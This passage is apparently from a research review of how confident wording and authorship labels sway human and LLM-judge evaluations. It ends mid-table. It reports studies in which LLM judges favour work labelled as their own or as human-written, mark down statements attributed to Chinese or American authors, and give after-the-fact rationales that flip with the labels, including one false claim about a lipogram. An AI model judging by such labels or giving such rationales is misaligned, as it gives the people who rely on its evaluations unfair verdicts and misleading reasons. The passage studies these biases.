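In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) preregistered the prediction that more confident answers would be more persuasive, and found it only partly right. Each of their 304 participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion on a slider, read an AI's response and then rated them again. A language model wrote each response with little or much detail, then made hedged and confident versions by adding phrases such as "It is not clear" or "Undoubtedly". The medium-confidence version had no such phrases.

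Wu and colleagues measured changes in belief in two ways. They put each belief on a scale from −50 (certainly false) to 50 (certainly true), leaving out zero so that everyone had to take a side. A belief switch means that the reader changed sides. The belief shift also counts smaller movements:

belief shift = *a* × (belief after − belief before)

where *a* is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A reader who moves from −20 to 10 after a supportive response has switched sides and has a shift of 30. One who moves from 20 to 45 has a shift of 25 but has not switched.

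Detailed responses with no phrases of certainty or doubt changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved beliefs towards the AI's position but made fewer readers change sides. This agrees with the preference data, where raters chose plain text slightly more often than text with phrases of certainty. One possible reason is that plain statements already sound sure, so a word like "Undoubtedly" adds little confidence and may sound like a sales pitch to someone who disagrees.

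The study also exposed a weakness in many sets of hedged answers. Some readers may not recognise that a hedged answer makes the same claim as the plain one, and for them the versions do not have the same content. People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, partly because they had misread it. When Wu and colleagues measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%. Moves away from the AI were also more likely when it expressed low confidence.

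The hesitant phrases in this study included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", one of the refusal-like weakeners in EMBER. The same problem affects *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which built its dataset by asking a language model for 50 sentences per question at five levels of confidence. The sentences were all supposed to convey the same answer, but the lowest level called for a refusal to reply, which can't convey one. Asking readers what they think each version claims, as Wu and colleagues did, is an easy way to catch such cases.

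In the fact-checking half of this study, the AI was always right, so moving towards its position was always an improvement. The results therefore can't show whether confident wording would have made people believe something false.

### Whether readers can check the answer

Wording had the largest effect in an experiment that gave readers no other basis for judging the answer. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the first words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, nearly 90% when it was plain, and about 10% when it expressed doubt.

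Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw the model's whole explanations but could seldom evaluate them. In the multiple-choice experiments, they answered each question after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. For the trivia questions, participants were told not to look anything up. Because they knew so little about the questions, they had good reason to pay attention to how sure the model sounded.

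At the other extreme, EMBER's human judges had the correct answer in front of them and showed no clear effect of wording. The other experiments fall between the two. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and doubt expressed in the first person lowered their agreement with the AI by about 6 points. Park and colleagues' readers had the picture and the text, which is enough to catch a contradiction or an invented detail. Tone had its largest effect when the error was a missing step, which readers could not spot from anything on the page. These readers could also judge the verdict by their own moral views, and tone did not change how much they agreed with it.

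Readers also rely less on an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident. The figures come from only 27 people, and the study did not vary the wording of the AI's answers, but they suggest that uncertain readers are more open to outside influence.

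Being able to check an answer is not enough if checking takes effort. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. In answers produced with no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers still reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. In Kim and colleagues' study, 92.9% of the people without an AI searched the web, but only 19.1% of those who had the AI's plain answers did. Comparing an answer with a reference takes seconds, whereas checking a medical claim takes minutes, so the effort of checking probably explains the pattern better than whether checking is possible.

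The experiments differ in other ways that could produce some of the same pattern:

- Steyvers and colleagues' participants each saw 40 answers in several styles, which draws attention to the wording. Park and colleagues' participants saw only one.
- "I am not sure that the answer is A" expresses much more doubt than a "might" in the middle of a paragraph.
- A probability estimate can register a small change in belief that a yes-or-no choice would miss.

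A direct test would show everyone the same plain and hedged answers, and give a randomly chosen group a reference answer as well. None of these experiments did that. If wording affects people's judgments because answers are hard to check, its effect should be much smaller in the group with the reference.

### Doubt that follows the errors

Hedges help a reader who can't check an answer only if they appear where the errors are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with 210 people, who read messages from an AI that was following instructions to place puzzle pieces and judged whether it had placed each piece correctly. Hedges lowered people's belief that a piece was in the right place. When the researchers used the true placements to decide where to hedge, people became better at telling right placements from wrong ones, by about as much as when they could see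 the board.

In another condition, messages contained a hedge when the AI's own uncertainty passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 51% of messages were hedged, close to the 52% of placements that were wrong. People did not show the same improvement, because the AI's uncertainty was only a weak sign of whether it had made a mistake, and many of the hedges were therefore in the wrong places.

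People may follow an AI's certainty more closely than the quality of its advice, even when that certainty is a poor guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high and also when its advice was correct. Certainty accounted for about 12% of the variation the analysis left to explain, compared with 3% for correctness. Both effects were small in absolute terms, with high certainty raising people's confidence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

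People can learn how much to trust an AI's expressions of confidence if they find out whether its answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds of the capitals game, this time with full answers and feedback after each round. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. When the AI always expressed certainty in correct answers and doubt in wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

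For two other groups, five of the first 20 answers broke this rule. One group saw confident wrong answers, and the other saw doubtful correct ones. The remaining 30 rounds followed the rule for both groups. In those rounds, participants who had seen doubtful correct answers made the right choice 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen confident wrong answers. The 86% group had also begun to rely on some of the doubtful answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying. Still, the difference suggests that a few confident mistakes can damage readers' use of an AI's confidence phrases for longer than a few unnecessary hedges do.

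## The same answer labelled as written by a person or by an AI

In two experiments, people and LLM judges evaluated the same texts, labelled as written either by a person or by an AI. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both trusted an answer more when it was labelled as written by a person. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) concluded that labels mainly affect people and that LLM judges are "largely source-agnostic" by comparison. The judges' scores in the two experiments are more alike than these conclusions suggest.

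### Crossing the true source with the stated one

If every answer carries its true label, readers' preference for human or AI answers could come from the label or from the text. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, matched in length and format. Experts checked that the two kinds of answer were comparable. Each answer could then appear under either label, which gives four combinations of true and stated source. The table shows the average trust of 40 participants on a five-point scale.

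| True author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.67 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 3.85 |
| Both authors | 3.80 | 3.67 | – |

Each row compares the same set of answers under different labels. The human label raised scores by 0.11 points for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's, so its effect hardly depended on who had actually written the text.

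Each column shows scores for different texts under the same label. GPT-4o's answers scored 0.25 points higher than the professionals' under the human label and 0.22 higher under the AI label. These gaps aren't evidence of bias, because GPT-4o's answers may have been clearer or more complete.

The label and the true source had opposite effects on trust, and the effect of the true source was larger. An experiment with only true labels would have compared 3.67 with 3.78 and shown that readers trusted the AI's answers slightly more, but it would not have shown the penalty for the AI label.

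Each participant rated 12 answers, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels, so nobody could remember an earlier rating of the same answer. The 40 participants gave 480 ratings in total, fewer than the 600 combinations of 150 questions, two answers and two labels. Counterbalancing keeps the comparison fair on average, but the estimate is less precise than if many people had rated every version.

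The paper gives two p-values for the label effect, from two analyses. A mixed analysis of variance gives p < .001, with an effect size of 0.39. Generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for similarity between one person's ratings, give p = .01, with a standardised effect of 0.23. The second p-value is the one printed beside the means above. For the true source, the regression gives p < .001, and p = .024 apparently comes from the analysis of variance. Both analyses support a label effect, but they differ on whether the evidence is stronger for the label or for the true source.

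It is also unclear which labels participants saw. The paper gives them as "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated" when describing the design, but as "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence" when describing the screen. If participants saw the second pair, the human label also implied expertise, and some of the 0.13-point gap may reflect trust in professionals.

### Eight LLM judges

Sun and colleagues gave the same task to eight LLM judges. Four were commercial models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), and four had downloadable weights (GPT-OSS-120B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2). All eight scored answers higher under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. All eight also scored GPT-4o's answers above the professionals', regardless of label.

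The "trust" score averages 13 ratings, only some of which concern trust. The judges rated whether they could believe the information, but also whether it was clearly structured and easy to read. An author's identity may be a reasonable clue to reliability, but it has no bearing on how easy a text is to read. Separate results for each item would show whether the label changed only the ratings for which it could be relevant. If readability ratings fell too, the label must have affected the judges' whole assessment, as a bad overall impression seemed to do for the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

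### Eye movements, attention weights and a placebo label

Eye-tracking showed that the 40 participants fixated on the label more often when it named a human, and on the answer more often when the label named an AI. Sun and colleagues suggest that people used the human label as a shortcut but examined the content more closely when the label named an AI.

They looked for something similar inside six open-weight models. When a language model produces its next token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it draws from that token. The researchers took these weights from the model's last layer at the moment it gave its rating. A label is much shorter than an answer, so they divided by length:

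density of a region = total attention to the region / number of tokens in it

log ratio = log(density of the label / density of the answer)

A log ratio above zero means the label received more attention per token than the answer. Suppose a 10-token label receives 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%. The densities are 0.5% and 0.2% per token, so the log ratio is log(2.5), or about 0.92, even though the answer received eight times as much attention in total. The log ratio was above zero in every model, and higher under the human label than under the AI label.

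The other internal measure was the model's uncertainty about its rating. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to each rating *y* from 1 to 5, then

entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

Entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one rating and 1.61 when all five ratings are equally likely. It was generally higher under the AI label.

The similarity between gaze and attention doesn't show that attention to the label caused the higher scores. An attention weight shows where one layer draws information from, but not how the model uses it. Earlier layers may also have mixed information from the label into other tokens. Gaze has a similar limit, since someone may look at a label longer because they believe it or because they doubt it. Sun and colleagues accept that their measures are only correlates, and propose removing or moving the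 label's tokens to see whether attention and trust change together.

The study's placebo label provides good evidence for this caution. It showed "[TAG]" in place of the author, with the same position and format as the other labels. The placebo often drew the most attention of the three labels, yet its trust scores were closer to the human label's than to the AI label's. If attention to a label were enough to raise trust, the placebo should have had the highest scores.

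The placebo scores also suggest that most of the gap between the human and AI labels is a penalty for the AI label. However, the placebo's bracketed "TAG" looks like an unfilled template, which might itself affect the scores. A neutral label that reads naturally, such as "Source of the answer: Collection B", would avoid this. The published placebo results cover only models, so they can't show which label moved people's ratings.

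### Fallacies under five labels

Nahar and colleagues asked about logic instead of trust. For each of 48 news articles on fairly neutral topics, they used one comment with sound reasoning and one with a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only the stated source varied.

The 505 participants each read 32 comments, half of them fallacious, and rated the logical accuracy of the reasoning from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either the same one of four labels on every comment or no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and the judges' columns in the table are averages of the three models' results.

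| Stated author | People, sound | People, fallacious | Judges, sound | Judges, fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.87 | 2.40 | 3.38 | 2.42 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.39 | 2.49 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 2.43 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.18 | 2.36 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 3.12 | 2.35 |

The labels made no significant difference to people's ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments scored 0.76 to 0.97 points higher under the two human-led labels than otherwise. People rated sound comments 1.47 points above fallacious ones without a label, but only 0.42 points above them under the human label. The human label therefore made people much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than raising their ratings of all comments.

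People in the two human-led groups also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others, which suggests that they read less critically. They were no less confident in their ratings. At the end of the study, people who had seen the human label rated their trust in the commenter at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for those who had seen the AI label.

The two mixed labels had very different effects. When Nahar and colleagues asked how the comments had been written, people tended to interpret "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas that a person had checked. Only 67.3% of the people given the second label could identify it afterwards, but excluding everyone who misidentified their label left the logic results essentially unchanged.

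People who saw no label rated fallacies about the same as people who saw the AI label, so the change in ratings came from the human label. The judges, by contrast, gave nearly the same scores with no label as with the human label, and lower scores under both AI-led labels. This matches the placebo result, in which the AI label accounted for most of the effect.

### Do the two experiments disagree about LLM judges?

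Nahar and colleagues base their conclusion on pairwise tests, which showed no significant difference between any two labels for any of their three main judges. But their overall test across the five labels was significant (p < .001), and every judge scored sound comments lower under the AI label than under the human one (3.23 versus 3.50 for GPT-5.2, 3.46 versus 3.67 for Gemini, and 2.67 versus 3.00 for Claude). Averaged over sound and fallacious comments, the gap was 0.20 points, which is larger than the 0.13-point gap among the people in the health experiment.

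The same difference appears when the judges are prompted either to reason step by step or to act as an expert in logic. Across three prompts, three judges and two kinds of comment, the human label has a higher average than the AI label in all 18 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same comments, but random variation would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

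The pairwise tests probably missed this because they were not very sensitive. They treated each judge and each kind of comment separately, which left 48 comments per test, and then corrected for ten pairs of labels. Sun and colleagues had up to 300 answers for each judge and compared the same answers under both labels. Each of their scores also averaged 13 ratings, so it could show smaller changes than a single whole-number rating from 1 to 5.

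Other explanations fare less well, at least for the judges:

- GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models can't explain the different conclusions about those two.
- People saw both labels in the health experiment and only one in the fallacy experiment. This can't have affected LLM judges that assess each text in a separate conversation.
- The author's identity is more relevant to trust than to logic, so the trust question might produce a larger effect. Neither experiment put both questions to the judges. The health experiment's scores for individual judges appear only in a chart, which makes exact comparison difficult.
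- A judge may be unable to verify a health claim, whereas a fallacy is visible in the comment itself. This should make labels matter less for arguments, but among people they mattered far more.

One study could test the last two together by asking the same judges about trust and logic for both the health answers and the comments.

As Nahar and colleagues point out, the AI label lowered the judges' scores for sound and fallacious comments alike, so the judges could still distinguish the two. The gap between them was 0.90 points under the human label and 0.77 under the AI label, and the change was not significant. An LLM judge could therefore help catch fallacies that people miss under a human label, but still be unfair to a system whose answers carry an AI label.

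The results for people are harder to reconcile. The label gap was 0.13 points for health answers and 0.82 for fallacious comments. One possible reason is that participants in the health experiment saw both labels, so they could guess what the study was about and try to be fair. In the fallacy experiment, each person saw only one label, repeated 32 times, which may have shaped their whole approach to the task. That would also fit the faster reading.

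In experiments on confident wording, presentation usually mattered less when readers could check the answer. The large effect on fallacies is also an exception to that pattern, because everything needed to spot a fallacy was on the screen. People who saw no label mostly spotted the fallacies, so the human label may have made readers less willing to check.

### Literary style with the labels swapped

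In a third experiment, labels affected models more than people. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest telling in each of the same styles. Evaluators saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style.

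The three conditions show the same pair of passages with no labels, correct labels or reversed labels. The matching is between these conditions, because the two passages in a pair are different texts and so are not a matched answer set. Any preference for one of the texts is present in every condition, so it cancels when one condition is subtracted from another. The table shows how often evaluators chose the AI's version.

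| Labels | 556 people | 13 models | 14 models judging 14 AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 14 models each wrote in all 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's. It shows that the effect is not specific to GPT-4's writing. In the first experiment, each of the 13 models had a larger label effect than people did.

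A shift of 34.3 points in choices is not comparable to a gap of 0.2 on a five-point scale. Swapping the labels gives one text the human label and takes it from the other, so both changes push the choice in the same direction. The evaluator must also choose one text, so a small but consistent preference can decide many choices between closely matched texts, as GPT-4o-mini's preference for assertive wording showed.

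The original labels also differed in prestige. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so only the first named a published author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment on the models with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". Both pairs produced a similar bias. They did not repeat the experiment with people. The effect in people remained after excluding those who already knew the book, but a reader who has never heard of Queneau can still infer from the label that somebody thought the text worth translating.

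One of the styles, the lipogram, avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Queneau's version (in Wright's translation) has no "e", whereas GPT-4's has nine. Models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time when it was labelled as written by an AI and 63.9% of the time when it was labelled as written by a person. The reason GPT-4o mini gave for its choice was, wrongly, that the text left out the letter throughout. People chose GPT-4's version less often under the human label (18.2% of 33 people) than under the AI label (38.7% of 31 people), though both groups were small.

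The models' explanations changed along with their choices. For the Cockney style, Queneau's version spells the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's relies on words such as "bloke" and "geezer". With correct labels, models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39, and one dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". With the labels reversed, they chose it 35 times out of 39, and the same model called it "more natural and less forced".

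Haverals and Martin measured how common such reversals were by comparing 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second experiment. In each pair, one model judged the same two texts with correct and with reversed labels. The choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. Some of those changes may have been unrelated to the label, but their direction suggests that few were. The AI's version gained 25.8 points overall, so about 29% of the pairs must have switched to the text that had gained the human label, and only about 3% to the text that had lost it.

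When a model argued both times about whether a text followed a formal rule, its argument switched sides in 30.1% of pairs, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. This is surprising because following a rule should be less open to interpretation than clarity. But the models explained their choices after making them, so these figures describe how they defended those choices and may not show what caused them.

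### Authors from different countries

The difference between a human label and an AI label can also be almost zero. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 statements each on 24 social and political topics. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0% to 100%. They rated each statement under ten conditions: with no source, or attributed to a person, a person from China, France or the USA, an unnamed LLM, or one of the four models by name. This gave 192,000 ratings in total.

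Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, compared with giving no source. For o3-mini it raised agreement by 0.60. Attributing the statement to "a person" had similarly small effects. Average agreement without a source was above 90%, so a label could lower it much more than raise it. The type of question may also help explain the small effects, since a model can agree with a political statement without judging its author's skill or reliability.

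Nationality had much larger effects. Attribution to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, and most in Deepseek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed. Its agreement fell by 6.18 points over all topics and by 24.43 points on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.22 points for Grok 2, 2.64 for o3-mini and 4.51 for Mistral, though Mistral's fall was not statistically significant. Agreement was also lower for "a person from China" than for "a person", which works here as a placebo label, so attribution to a human can't explain the fall.

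Individual statements show what may be happening. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement did not fit the American system.

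Germani and Spitale therefore suggest that the models associate authors with their government's position and mark down statements that depart from it, rather than simply being biased against Chinese people. This association would also explain why the effect was strongest on international relations and absent on the environment. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to a Chinese person.

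If this explanation is right, the label changed which question the models were answering. A rating of 0% for the statement on Taiwan would then mean that the attribution seemed implausible, not that the model had found fault with the argument. Researchers could test this by asking separately whether the statement is convincing and whether the named author is likely to have written it. If the model was confusing the two questions, the author's nationality should affect the second answer much more than the first.

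## The same work labelled as the judge's own or another model's

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models' answers. It can be measured by counting how often a judge picks its own answer, but the judge may do so because the answer is better, because its style is familiar, or because the judge can't detect that it is wrong. A matched answer set can separate the effect of authorship from these explanations by labelling the same work as the judge's own or as another model's.

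### Why a judge may pick its own answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers could not determine whether models favour their own answers. They saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

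A judge might also recognise its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from other people's and models' summaries 73.5% of the time. When they trained models to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. On one of two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the labels were false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or when Llama 2 was the judge.

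To avoid counting well-earned wins, later studies looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a problem with this. A question that a model answered wrongly is often one it finds hard to judge, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the rival answer the same:

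excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, so only the 20.0-point difference could be self-preference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 30.6% and 35.7%, so it rated other models' wrong answers slightly higher than its own.

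Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. That figure matches the plain average of the reductions in self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and task. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' errors, and capping those at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The 50 combinations exclude the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own.

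The control shows that authorship mattered much less than the raw counts suggested, at least for these judges, most of which date from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't explain the remaining tenth, which could come entirely from a preference for familiar writing, since another model's wrong answer differs from the judge's own in style as well as authorship.

### Judging choices instead of writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models select story constraints instead of writing stories. They gave ten language models a fixed pool of 200 constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a feature of style. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had used the same pool in *Style over Story* to study what models like in stories. Each model chose the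 20 constraints it found most useful for writing a single story, and did so 30 times, which gave 300 selections. The same ten models then judged the selections.

All selections use the same sentences, so no judge can recognise its own phrasing. The choices still differ between models. Two selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints on average, whereas two random selections would share two. A classifier that compared each selection with its five closest neighbours correctly identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

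In the blind experiment, each judge scored all 300 selections three times without being told who had made them, 9,000 runs in all. The judges gave each selection marks from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, whether the constraints depend on one another ("dimensionality") and whether they add up to a story worth telling ("tellability").

Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, which gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models, scored their own selections significantly lower than other models'.

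### Taking out quality and severity

To separate self-preference from the quality of the selections, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that combines effects common to all the data with adjustments for individual groups:

score = β₀ + β_S · *self* + *j* + *m* + *c* + error

Here *self* is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The term *j* adjusts for how generous the judge is, *m* for how good the selecting model's choices are in general, and *c* for the particular selection. The regression estimates them all together. Suppose the overall average is 4.4, a judge usually scores 0.5 below it, and selections by the same model usually score 0.6 above it. The judge would then be expected to give its own selections about 4.5. If it gives them 4.7, the extra 0.2 points count towards β_S, the self-preference coefficient.

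With all ten judges, β_S was 0.181, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used little of the scale, with at least 81% of their marks on every dimension falling on two neighbouring values. Without those two, β_S dropped to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Removing them made such a difference even though neither judge scored its own selections much differently from the rest (the gaps were +0.04 for Llama and −0.08 for Mistral). This is probably because the regression assumes that every judge scores weak selections lower. Mistral gave its own selections 5.94 on average and the others 6.02. If the other judges put Mistral's selections 0.8 points below average, the regression predicts that Mistral will give them about 5.2, and its failure to mark them down shows up as a bonus of 0.7.

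Dropping judges can also bias the result, so Chae and colleagues ran a check that kept all ten and let the effect of *self* vary between judges. The average effect was still 0.181, but its interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, which includes zero. This does not prove that self-preference is absent. The effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

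Chae and colleagues also take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But that explanation mainly concerns how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. These judges had written none of the sentences and saw them in shuffled order, so the test would not detect a preference for familiar prose.

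### True and false labels on the same selections

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs for each of ten judges. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points of each other on average and within one point on each dimension. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times labelled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", for a total of 4,800 runs.

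| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In a second mixed-effects model of the scores in the table, the "own" label adds 0.43 points to a baseline of 4.48 out of 7. Having really made the selection adds 0.02, and the combination of the two subtracts 0.01. Only the label's coefficient is statistically significant.

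Every selection appeared under both labels, so the pairs matter only for comparing the two rows. The small difference between the rows mainly confirms that the matching worked.

### The blind score as a baseline

A gap of 0.43 could mean that judges raise their scores for work labelled as their own, lower them for work labelled as another model's, or both. Chae and colleagues therefore subtracted each judge's blind scores from its labelled ones. A positive difference under the "own" label is inflation, and a negative difference under the "other" label is deflation.

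| Judge | Change under "own" label | Change under "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

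All ten judges scored higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other". Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

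That penalty may come from the mention of a language model rather than from the distinction between self and other. Only the "other" label mentions one, and LLM judges also gave lower scores to answers labelled as written by an AI. A third label that doesn't mention AI, such as "another participant's selection", would show how much of the penalty remains.

The baseline has a weakness too. In the published example, the blind prompt lacks the labelled prompt's opening sentence, which states that the selection was made earlier as the most useful for writing a story. If that sentence makes a judge stricter, scores fall under both labels, as Llama's did. A prompt with the same sentence but no named maker would be a better baseline. This problem doesn't affect the gap between the two labels, which is calculated without the baseline.

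The same sentence suggests another reason for the inflation. A judge told that it chose these constraints as the most useful would contradict itself by giving them a low mark, so it might be keeping its verdicts consistent rather than favouring itself.

### Real names bring reputations

Chae and colleagues avoided naming any model because of an earlier experiment by Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), reported in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with the true model names, and with the names swapped in two different ways. The table shows how often each judge chose its own post as the best of the three. Dashes mark figures the paper's text doesn't clearly give.

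| Judge, who also wrote the post | No label | Labelled "Claude" | Labelled "ChatGPT" | Labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | – | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 51.4% | – | 11.3% |

The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, whichever model was judging. Gemini chose its own posts least often when they were labelled "Gemini" and most often when they were labelled "Claude". Saraf and colleagues write that, under one set of false labels, judges consistently favoured the posts they believed to be their own. But in both of their examples the judge favoured posts labelled as another model's. Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude", and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT".

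The judges' scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 percentage points, while the share of first choices moved by up to 50. As in other experiments, forcing a choice makes a preference look larger. Each change of labels also renamed the two competing posts, so a jump in the table may partly come from their new names.

For a judge that sees its own name, two effects add up:

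effect of its own name = reputation of the name + self-preference

Other judges' reactions to the same name give an estimate of how much its reputation affects choices. With true labels, Claude chose its own posts 13.3 points more often than without labels, and ChatGPT also chose Claude's posts about 11 points more often. That leaves only about 2 points for self-preference, which is too little to count as evidence of it with just ten titles.

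A model's reputation can also vary from judge to judge, which makes this subtraction less reliable. Popov put model names in filenames and found that rivals' names had small effects, in different directions for different judges.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) kept the model name attached to the work fixed and changed the identity they gave the judge, GPT-4o. When accessed through the API, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, so they could tell it that it was ChatGPT or Gemini. They then asked it to rate a proposal for security software that ran on one of the two models.

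| GPT-4o told that it is | Software runs on GPT | Software runs on Gemini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.741 | 5.621 | +0.120 |
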